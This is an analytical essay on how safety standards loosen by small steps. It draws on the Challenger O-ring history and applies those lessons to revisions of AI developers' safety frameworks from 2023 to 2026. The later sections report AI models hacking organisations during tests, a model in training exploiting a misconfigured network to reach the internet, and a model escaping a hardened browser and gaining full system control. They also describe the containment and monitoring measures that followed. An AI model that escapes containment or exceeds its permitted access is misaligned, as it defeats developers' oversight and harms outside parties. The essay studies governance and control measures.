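# Institutional designs that resist the gradual loosening of AI safety standards

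## How safety standards loosen by small steps

A safety standard is a stated requirement for how safe a system must be, or what safeguards it must have, before someone takes a particular step with it, such as launching a spacecraft or selling a drug. A relaxation is any change that allows something the standard would previously have stopped. Organisations tend to loosen a standard through a series of relaxations and seldom drop it outright. Each relaxation seems justified at the time, and the total change becomes clear only when someone adds them up.

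AI safety standards are new, and companies wrote many of them for themselves. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework that December. The central part of a framework is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the framework (or a law) requires a stated response. For example, a developer might promise to guard a model more closely against theft once the model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Companies can revise the frameworks they write, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both done so. Older industries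 have longer records of what happens to standards under pressure, and one of the fullest comes from the American space shuttle program.

### The Challenger O-rings

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift each shuttle off the pad. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built them in segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments against the burning gas inside. The shuttle Challenger broke up on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, and a Presidential Commission traced the loss to one of these joints. Neither Thiokol nor NASA had originally expected hot gas to touch the rings at all.

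Engineers warned about the joint before the first flight. In a 1977 pressure test, it opened under load, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that it would close. Engineers at Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, wrote in January 1978 that proper sealing was "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". Thiokol doubted that the test showed a serious problem, and the basic design stayed the same.

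On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. The design was originally expected to prevent any erosion, yet nobody raised the damage at the top-level readiness review for the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system. After two more rings eroded on a flight in February 1984, Thiokol's engineers calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. A laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held pressure, which left a margin of about 5 per cent. NASA cleared the next flight on that basis and accepted in writing that some erosion might occur, replacing the original expectation of no erosion with a limit on how much was acceptable.

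In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest launch so far. Gas blew past primary rings, and for the first time heat reached a backup ring. Thiokol judged the condition undesirable but acceptable. An eighteen-page briefing noted that cold made such leaks more likely, but the version that reached NASA headquarters was a single chart that left temperature out. In April a primary ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and never sealed. The backup ring held, but it eroded too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint", a formal bar on flying with an open problem, and then waived it for six flights in a row.

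Each round followed much the same steps. A shuttle returned with damage, engineers acknowledged it and reviewed the evidence, managers formally accepted the risk, and another shuttle flew. The reviewers compared new damage with damage they had already accepted (it was "within the data base", in NASA's phrase), so a check that looked strict each time allowed them to accept more damage over the years. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, likened this to Russian roulette, since NASA treated each safe return as a sign that the risk had fallen. Safe returns are weak evidence of lower risk. NASA had completed 24 launches without a loss, but a vehicle that fails on average once in 25 launches has a 38 per cent chance of doing the same, if the launches are independent.

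On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers recommended by telephone against launching with the rings below 53°F. The forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. The 53°F limit came from the coldest earlier flight, which had scorched a backup ring, so even the engineers arguing for caution were now using a damaged flight as their reference. Marshall officials attacked the reasoning, and one said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Their senior vice president told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company then recommended launching. Lund later told the Presidential Commission that he and his colleagues had ended up trying to prove that the motor would fail, whereas every earlier review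 had required them to prove that it was ready.

They could not prove it, although there was a strong hint in the flight record. The rings had shown heat damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, compared with three incidents in the twenty flights at 66°F or warmer. The managers that night compared only the flights with damage, and among those, temperature seemed to make no difference.

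The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this process the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation comes to accept departures from its own standard as normal. In a passage reprinted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she disagrees with Feynman and denies that anyone was playing Russian roulette, because engineering analysis and the successful flights had convinced managers and engineers alike that flying was safe. Her later essay *System Effects* explains why the warnings failed to alarm them. Some signals were mixed, because a clean flight might follow a bad one. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur, and others came so often that they became routine. NASA did stop flying for defects it saw as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but its schedule left no time for a thorough study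 of an ambiguous problem that the vehicle seemed to tolerate.

The evidence mostly favours Vaughan. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who fought hardest against the launch, testified that he had been comfortable flying within the range of past experience. But he had also warned his managers in July 1985 that the joint could cost lives, so the deviance never seemed equally normal to everyone. The disagreement affects the choice of safeguard, because discipline might deter managers who knowingly gamble but does little about people who sincerely believe the revised limit. Honest successors judging by the same standard would probably reach the same conclusion. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to falling foam, another fault that its engineers had seen for years and come to regard as tolerable.

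### Drift under cost and workload

Other organisations face the same pressures as NASA. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) presents a general model of them, based on decades of research at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory into industrial accidents. In the model, people work inside a space with three edges. Past one edge the firm fails financially, past another the workload becomes unacceptable, and past the third the work is no longer safe. Inside the space, people have some freedom in how they do the job and keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of molecules in a gas. These variations move the work towards the edge of safety because management pushes for lower cost and staff look for less effort.

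People often fail to notice that standards are loosening because hazardous systems have several layers of protection. When one layer lapses, no accident follows, so nobody learns that it has gone. The decisions that loosen standards are also spread among different people. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium, separate parts of the operation had each cut costs or made adjustments in matters such as loading, docking and crew schedules, and none of them could see how much the others had already reduced safety. Rasmussen concluded that many accidents need only a trigger, and that if one mistake had not set them off, another would have.

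Rasmussen's model suggests that widening the safety margin may achieve little, because people adapt and use up the extra margin. Campaigns for a better safety culture counter the drift only while someone sustains them. Rasmussen preferred to identify the boundary explicitly, make it visible to the people working near it and let them practise coping with it. The evidence for all this comes largely from accident inquiries, and drift that stops short of disaster rarely gets an inquiry. The simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the behaviour he described, which supports the model's logic but does not show how common such drift is.

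In Rasmussen's model, practice moves gradually towards a fixed boundary, while in Vaughan's account the organisation's idea of where the boundary lies also shifts. NASA had both problems at once.

### Five routes

A standard can loosen in at least five ways, and the shuttle programme supplies an example of each.

The most obvious way to loosen a safety standard is to reword it. NASA did this when it revised its written rationale for shuttle flights to allow some gas to reach the booster O-rings.

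An organisation can also loosen a standard by granting exceptions while leaving the rule unchanged. NASA required most shuttle subsystems to survive a failure and still end the mission safely. In December 1982 the Marshall Space Flight Center conceded that the backup O-ring in the booster joint was unreliable once the joint had opened, so the joint no longer met the requirement. NASA issued a waiver the following March, days before the next launch.

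People can loosen a standard by reinterpreting its words. Under a 1980 Marshall letter, a launch constraint remained in force until engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy understood a constraint as only a duty to present the latest data at the readiness review, so in practice it no longer blocked a launch.

A safety standard can also loosen without any change in its wording if people change how they measure against it. NASA's flight reviews compared the worst erosion that analysis allowed, 0.090 inches, with the 0.095 inches that a ring had survived in the laboratory, which gave a margin of 5 per cent. When the commission asked Mulloy what he meant by a wide margin, he compared the worst erosion seen so far in that type of joint, 0.053 inches, with a later test result of 0.125 inches, and arrived at a factor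 of about two and a half for the same rings.

The last way a standard loosens is that nobody enforces it. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but Marshall did not, and nobody made it comply.

Some of these routes leave more evidence than others. A reworded rule can be compared with the old text, but a rule that people have stopped enforcing looks exactly as it did before. A safeguard that protects only the wording therefore leaves the other four routes open, and those are harder to spot from outside.

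### Correction and erosion

Loosening a standard is sometimes right, because people who write one early know little about the hazard and may set the limit too tight or in the wrong place. The specification for the shuttle's O-rings, for example, allowed five glued joins in each ring, an arbitrary number. Good tests might have justified six, or forbidden any. Rasmussen argues more generally that written procedures cannot foresee every local condition, so operators who depart from them are often behaving sensibly. Civil servants can bring an office to a halt by following the rules to the letter. Rasmussen also notes that detailed American safety regulations typically took six to ten years to write, long enough for the technology to change.

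A device that blocked every relaxation would keep mistaken rules in place and tempt people to make quiet exceptions to them or not enforce them. A good device has to distinguish correction, where the rule was mistaken or knowledge has improved, from erosion, where the rule has merely become inconvenient.

People who loosen a safety standard can usually cite evidence for doing so. Thiokol had genuine calculations and laboratory tests, but they did not address the original reason for concern. They showed that a damaged ring could hold pressure under test conditions, while the Presidential Commission found that neither Thiokol nor NASA fully understood how the joint sealed. Favourable results counted as support for flying, but when the 0.171-inch erosion exceeded the model's limit, NASA blamed the preflight leak check, raised the pressure used in the check and kept flying. Both organisations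 knew that higher pressure could blow holes in the putty shielding the rings.

Proposing a change just before a deadline can also suggest loosening, but this is weaker evidence, since a genuine discovery can come at the same point. The more useful test is to compare the proposed change with the original standard and the reasons for it, ignoring every exception granted since. A correction should still look reasonable in that comparison. NASA's acceptance of O-ring erosion looked reasonable mainly when compared with the erosion it had accepted before.

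### Four questions for any device

Four questions help judge a mechanism meant to keep a standard in place: who can loosen the standard, whether outsiders can see it happen, what an organization gives up by keeping it, and what happens if a rival does not keep it.

At Marshall, Mulloy both imposed the launch constraint and had the power to waive it. The senior officials who approved Challenger's flight knew of neither the constraint nor the six waivers. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. People at the top of a large organisation depend on the assessments that project teams pass up to them, so it can happen without a conspiracy. She also records that keeping to the launch schedule helped NASA secure its annual funding from Congress. A delay would therefore harm the agency at once, while the harm from flying might never occur.

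Competition can make a safety standard harder to keep even when nobody has argued against it on its merits. Rasmussen found that shipowners competed so hard in the depressed market of the 1980s that insurers and national authorities lost much of their power to restrain them. A frontier AI developer faces similar pressure when it delays a model while its competitors release theirs.

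## What AI developers did to their own safety commitments, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's RSP went through eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, the last four within about three months. Anthropic (2026) lists the versions on a public page with notes on what each one changed. Outsiders can follow the revisions closely, although the notes give the company's own view.

### From version 1.0 to version 2.2

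Under version 1.0's if-then commitments, if a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic would apply a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, expecting to fill them in once it knew more about the models they would cover. If the safeguards for the next level were not ready in time, the company would pause development and deployment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, notes one exception. Anthropic might loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

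Anthropic released version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, after reviewing its own compliance and finding several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities, and in one domain the company had not designed its tests to establish the safety buffer the policy called for. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and better compliance tracking. The new version allowed six months between tests instead of three.

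Anthropic's explanation that rushing tests makes them worse is reasonable, and the company, unlike the managers at Marshall, told outsiders what had gone wrong. But after overrunning the time limit by three days, it extended the limit by three months, and a model can improve a good deal in that time. NASA had also responded to a breached limit by judging the breach tolerable and then moving the limit.

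Version 2.0 also turned the emergency exception into a competitor clause, a provision that lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones. The earlier exception required the rival to be reckless or malicious, but the new clause covered any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

The 2025 revisions were smaller, and they both tightened and loosened the policy. In March, version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. Version 2.2, on 14 May, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a foreign state's control; a revised footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision.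 That same month, it put ASL-3 safeguards into force and had to meet the standard for the first time.

### What version 3.0 changed

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. It added that confidently ruling out this ability was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model that pursued its own aims and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect without the threshold.

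| Matter | Up to version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | An implied promise to stop training and deployment if safeguards fell short | No such promise |
| Protecting models from theft by states | A requirement at higher capability levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, the lower at the work of an entry-level researcher | One threshold, at AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
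| Planning ahead | Safeguards for two capability levels beyond the present one | Safeguards for the next level only |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards, whatever competitors do |
| Radiological and nuclear risks | Part of the policy | Gone, without a stated reason |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Risk Reports every three to six months on the overall danger, and a roadmap of non-binding safety goals |

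Anthropic changed its commitment on the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights has the model. Anthropic had required its own future models to meet Security Level 4, a grade of protection against such theft defined by RAND, an American research organisation, that would keep out state-level attackers. It now only recommends that level to the industry. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate compliance document, as OpenAI (2026) has also done since May.

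Anthropic loosened its commitments on future safeguards but kept all the protections already in force. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Under the old policy, the company started from strict future safeguards and could lower them if rivals had nothing similar. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund also note that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even the commitments it kept.

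Anthropic revised the policy three more times that spring. In version 3.1, it explained that its research threshold meant a doubling of the overall pace of AI progress, not of researchers' productivity. It said this did not significantly change the policy, although models would probably have reached the threshold sooner under the productivity reading. It also said it could still pause whenever it saw fit, even where the RSP did not require it. Version 3.2 tightened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to match the danger more closely, in Anthropic's view.

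### The argument over version 3.0

Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement of version 3.0 that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models knew enough biology to pass most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial left the question open, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such a study finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act, but the results were too ambiguous to make a strong case. American politics had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth.

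Anthropic also doubted that it could build the later safeguards alone. RAND described its highest security level, Level 5, as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but rejected the idea as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Loose definitions would also have weakened the standard, and outsiders would have found the change harder to notice.

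Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. Williams and Freund report that he called the move away from an implied promise to pause its biggest change. He thought such promises had never been a good idea. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to build defences against state attackers by then without pausing or nearly pausing, perhaps for years. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected that pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He also argued that drastic consequences distort judgement, because staff who know that crossing a threshold would halt the company have a reason to find that no model has crossed it. He preferred ambitious but achievable targets, such as the ASL-3 goal of blocking help with chemical and biological weapons.

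Critics replied that a promise Anthropic could rewrite at any time had never bound it. Williams and Freund accept part of this complaint, acknowledging that many people had understood the pause as binding despite the competitor clause and that Anthropic had not corrected them. If, as Karnofsky argued, the prospect of a pause distorts the judgement of the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, Anthropic could either remove the pause or let somebody else decide. It removed the pause, and required outside review of its Risk Reports only in narrow circumstances, saying that no well-established organisations existed to do more.

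Version 3.0 partly corrects the original standard. Anthropic learned after 2023 how poorly its tests determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that is a good reason to redraw thresholds. The change to the pause commitment is harder to defend this way. Anthropic promised to pause because a highly capable model without adequate safeguards would be dangerous, and nothing it had learned by 2026 made such a model safer. It had learned that governments were not going to make its rivals pause too, so pausing would put it at a greater disadvantage. This was only partly new to Anthropic, which by its own account recognised at the outset that one company would probably struggle to meet the later requirements, and hoped that governments would be helping by then.

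Williams and Freund, writing for themselves rather than for GovAI, disliked the new version at first but grew more positive as they studied it. Anthropic could have kept the promise, paused, and fallen behind. Or it could have kept the promise but used the competitor clause to escape it, which would have rewarded arguments that the extra risk was small. They prefer its decision to drop the promise and explain why, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also welcome the Risk Reports, which cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use and give the company's reasons for proceeding.

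However, they have serious reservations. They think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting such risks would cause less alarm than a halt. The company still largely assesses its own work. It could easily have bound itself in other ways, for example by promising minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability. The candour they praise lets outsiders see when a standard is relaxed, which NASA's senior officials could not do before Challenger, but it does little to stop the next relaxation.

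### The same retreat at other companies

Williams and Freund worried that other developers would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI had already weakened its commitments before version 3.0. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it moved persuasion, such as the use of AI for political manipulation, out of the framework and into its ordinary usage rules. It also reduced its risk levels to two, High and Critical, and allowed the release of a High-capability model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

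TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, a Romanian report based on a *Fortune* article, contrasts this with the earlier policy, which barred the release of any model above medium risk. According to the report, OpenAI might now release even a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that the company no longer required tests of models it had fine-tuned, meaning trained further for particular uses. He accused OpenAI of quietly reducing its safety commitments, though he welcomed the effort behind the update. How far the release rule loosened depends on how strictly OpenAI itself interprets "sufficiently minimize". The same revision required safeguards during development, as well as before release, for models that reach the Critical level.

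The widest survey of these changes is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts, some of them also campaigners, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a red line, and that some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Anthropic still earned the highest overall grade and led in five of the six areas. The institute advised the company, among other things, to reverse the "walk-back on pause commitments" in version 3.0.

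The evidence for this finding is stronger for Anthropic and OpenAI than for Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic's announcements confirm it, and the report of OpenAI's competitor clause is consistent with it. The Future of Life Institute urged Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments", but its summary of findings does not identify which wording changed, and its recommendations to Meta do not mention a pause. The institute also credited Google DeepMind with extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and models in internal use, and Meta with giving more detail on how it identifies risks. Both companies seem to have promised more analysis but less action on the results.

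### The delays of late 2026

Some developers became more cautious after a series of break-ins by their own models. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta and Google later reported that their models had done similar things during security tests.

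In August, OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes significant costs and delays to research, and reports that closer monitoring needs extra computing equal to about 20 per cent of that used by the work monitored. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said teams could not proceed until they met the new requirements.

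Containment failed again on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a misconfigured network setting and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese outlet IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. On 28 September, it stopped the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns about the model's unauthorised behaviour.

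In November, OpenAI set out stricter training rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It would train frontier models without live internet access and require a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. Teams of its strongest models now test the containment by trying to break out of the training system. IT之家 reports that a central control can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases.

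Anthropic followed on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay pre-training, the initial training stage, of its next model from November to January. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research its successors. The release pause may have been narrower, because UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* mentions only some models, along with a delay to the full internal deployment of one.

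### Standing rules and discretion

OpenAI's August pause is the most plausible example of a pause based on a standing rule. The company had preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, and its framework already required safeguards during development at that level. But the pause also followed the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI had halted some research work because of the break-in alone. The company said it was not reacting solely to the break-in, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds.

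The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like judgement. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cyberattack capabilities and AI self-improvement. A model's tendency to exceed its instructions fitted none of these categories, and the nearest match, "undermining safeguards", was listed only as a topic for further research. OpenAI still acted on the concern researchers raised. This counts in favour of discretion, since a developer following only its written thresholds could have released the model.

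By November, OpenAI had begun turning such judgements into procedure. In September, it had described safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to proceed, as an "aspirational north star" that it had yet to codify. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September guidance covered only reinforcement learning. The November rules cover every stage, but OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group. That summer, the Future of Life Institute had recommended that OpenAI's leaders lose the power to override the group.

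Anthropic has not cited a standing rule that required the delay. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no specific incident or concern had prompted it and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The company had raised its own standard for starting the next training run and will decide in January whether it has met that standard. Amodei called such steps voluntary and hoped to formalise them over time. In legal terms, Anthropic was using the freedom to pause that it had spelled out in version 3.1.

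In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that work on its risks needed time to keep up. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, then estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, much of it with the help of AI. That rate seems close to the research threshold in version 3.1, but the threshold uses a 2018 to 2024 baseline and covers AI progress as a whole.

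The delay also bears on Anthropic's February argument that a developer acting alone would fall behind. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, eleven days after its stock market debut. One day's trading is weak evidence, and staying competitive after a short delay does not show that the company would stay competitive after a long one. Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

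Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term. Outsiders can't tell in advance what it will do, because the company both sets the standard and decides whether it has met it. Amodei now wants legislation that would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. That is close to the promise Anthropic removed from the RSP in February, except that regulators could enforce it.

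## Thresholds fixed in advance

A developer that judges each model as it arrives decides whether to proceed at the moment when it has the most to lose by stopping. Fixing a threshold in advance moves part of that decision earlier. It sets a level of danger and a response before any model reaches that level, while nobody yet stands to lose a release or a training run.

Economists have a reason to prefer deciding in advance, and it applies even when the people who would decide later are wise and honest. The advantage of waiting is that those people would know more.

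### Why an early decision can be better

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the reason in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They called the problem time inconsistency. The best plan today may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened. One of their examples is a flood plain. A government would like nobody to build there, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But once a town stands on the plain, protecting it is the better choice, and people build there because they foresee this.

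A developer can fall into the same trap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product team can build the safeguards for a dangerous model early at a cost of 3. If the model is finished before the safeguards are, the company can wait for them and lose 10 in business, or go ahead with an expected harm of 6. At that point, going ahead is the smaller loss. The product team is rewarded for shipping and bears none of the harm, so if it expects the company to go ahead, it has no reason to build the safeguards early, and the result is a loss of 6. If the team believes the company will wait whatever happens, it builds the safeguards early to avoid the delay, and the loss is only 3.

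The company in the second case never loses the 10. Its rule relies on a threat it would rather not carry out, which works only if the team believes it. A leader known for weighing each case on its merits can't get the same result, however good the leader's judgement. But if the team turns out to be unable to build the safeguards in time, a company that keeps its word loses 10, while a company using discretion would have lost only 6. Anthropic said roughly this about its promise to keep out state-level thieves.

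Work by another economist, Thomas Schelling, suggests where to put the line. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked how enemies who barely communicate manage to keep a war limited. They tend to settle on boundaries that both can recognise without discussion, such as a river or a complete absence of poison gas. Agreeing to use only some gas is harder, because each side can propose a different amount and neither has a reason to accept the other's figure. NASA's original expectation that hot gas would never touch the O-rings was a similarly conspicuous line. Once NASA had accepted some erosion, no particular depth was an obvious place to stop.

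### What makes a line bright

A bright line is a threshold where observation settles whether someone has crossed it and the response is fixed in advance. A speed limit comes close, because a camera can measure whether a driver exceeded it, a published table sets the fine, and the officer who issues the fine does not keep the money.

Each of those features matters. If nobody can observe the quantity, people argue about the evidence instead of the rule. If crossing the threshold is a matter of degree, they negotiate over how far it has been crossed. If crossing it triggers no automatic action, the only result is a meeting, as when the shuttle's booster manager treated a launch constraint as a duty to present data. And if whoever judges the crossing gains from a particular answer, the threshold can fail even when it has all the other features.

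Few AI safety frameworks have all four features, and some have no thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which METR found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Under most of these policies, the developer itself judges whether a threshold has been crossed.

### The European Union's 3 per cent limit

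The European Union has tested a fixed limit on government deficits for three decades. Under the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, member states should keep their annual deficits to no more than 3 per cent of national output. The number had little theory behind it. Guy Abeille, a French budget official, later recalled coming up with it in under an hour in 1981, for domestic use. But it is conspicuous, the deficit is a published statistic, and a breach starts a procedure that can end in fines for countries that use the euro. The main weakness was that the member states' finance ministers voted on each step, and many of them could expect to face the same vote one day.

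France and Germany exceeded the EU's limit on budget deficits in 2002 and again in 2003. The European Commission, the EU's executive, recommended moving to the next stage of the enforcement procedure against both. On 25 November 2003 the EU's finance ministers declined to adopt the recommendations and put the procedure on hold. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the suspension the following July but did not require the ministers to adopt the recommendations, and in 2005 governments revised the rules to allow more exceptions and longer deadlines. A 2011 reform made fines harder to block by requiring a large majority of ministers to stop one. Even so, when Spain and Portugal failed to correct their deficits in 2016, the Commission recommended fines of zero and the ministers agreed.

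EU countries have complied with the EU's fiscal rules in only somewhat over half of cases since 1998, according to a database kept by the secretariat of the European Fiscal Board. Wolf Heinrich Reuter (2015) found that EU governments kept their own national fiscal rules in about half the years he studied. He also found that public finances moved towards the limits after governments introduced them, so the rules had an influence even though governments often broke them.

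The 3 per cent deficit limit restrained governments with large deficits, but it also encouraged those with healthier budgets to relax towards it. Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender, in *Bunching at 3 Percent* (2018), compared actual deficits with an estimate of what they would have been without the limit. They found fewer large deficits but also fewer surpluses, with more results close to 3 per cent.

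Part of the improvement came only from accounting. Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff (2006) found that governments under the rule shifted borrowing into items that raised their debt without counting towards the deficit. Greece reported a deficit of 1.8 per cent of GDP for 1999, the year used to judge its entry to the euro, and later revised the figure to 3.4 per cent.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold and GPT-6 Astra

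Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal. In either case, the framework calls for OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

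That is a clear action, but the trigger uses debatable words such as "many" and "hardened". OpenAI chooses test scores in advance that indicate a model may have crossed the threshold, then uses "holistic judgment" to determine whether it has. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, makes a recommendation, the company's top leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The framework describes safeguards for the High level but leaves the Critical standard for later. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level.

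On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* (Fiegerman, 2026) reported that the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the same day that he wanted Astra generally available and hoped the delay would not be too long.

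OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by 18 August some Astra training and testing met the new requirements, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused. On 28 August the company restarted the large training run it had been holding back, one of several meant for future versions of Astra. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) formally placed the model at the Critical level and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. Astra had broken out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and in a hardened operating system it had turned an ordinary account into one with full control. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, initially to a limited set of organisations.

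OpenAI can fairly claim that it kept its rule, because it acted when it could not rule out a threshold crossing rather than waiting for proof. The framework allows development to resume once the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did so, and its safeguards included stronger isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and alignment tests that a model had to pass before employees could use it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as something the framework required. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company paused non-compliant work until the work complied. One of the new procedures sets a clearer line than anything in the framework. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if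 they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

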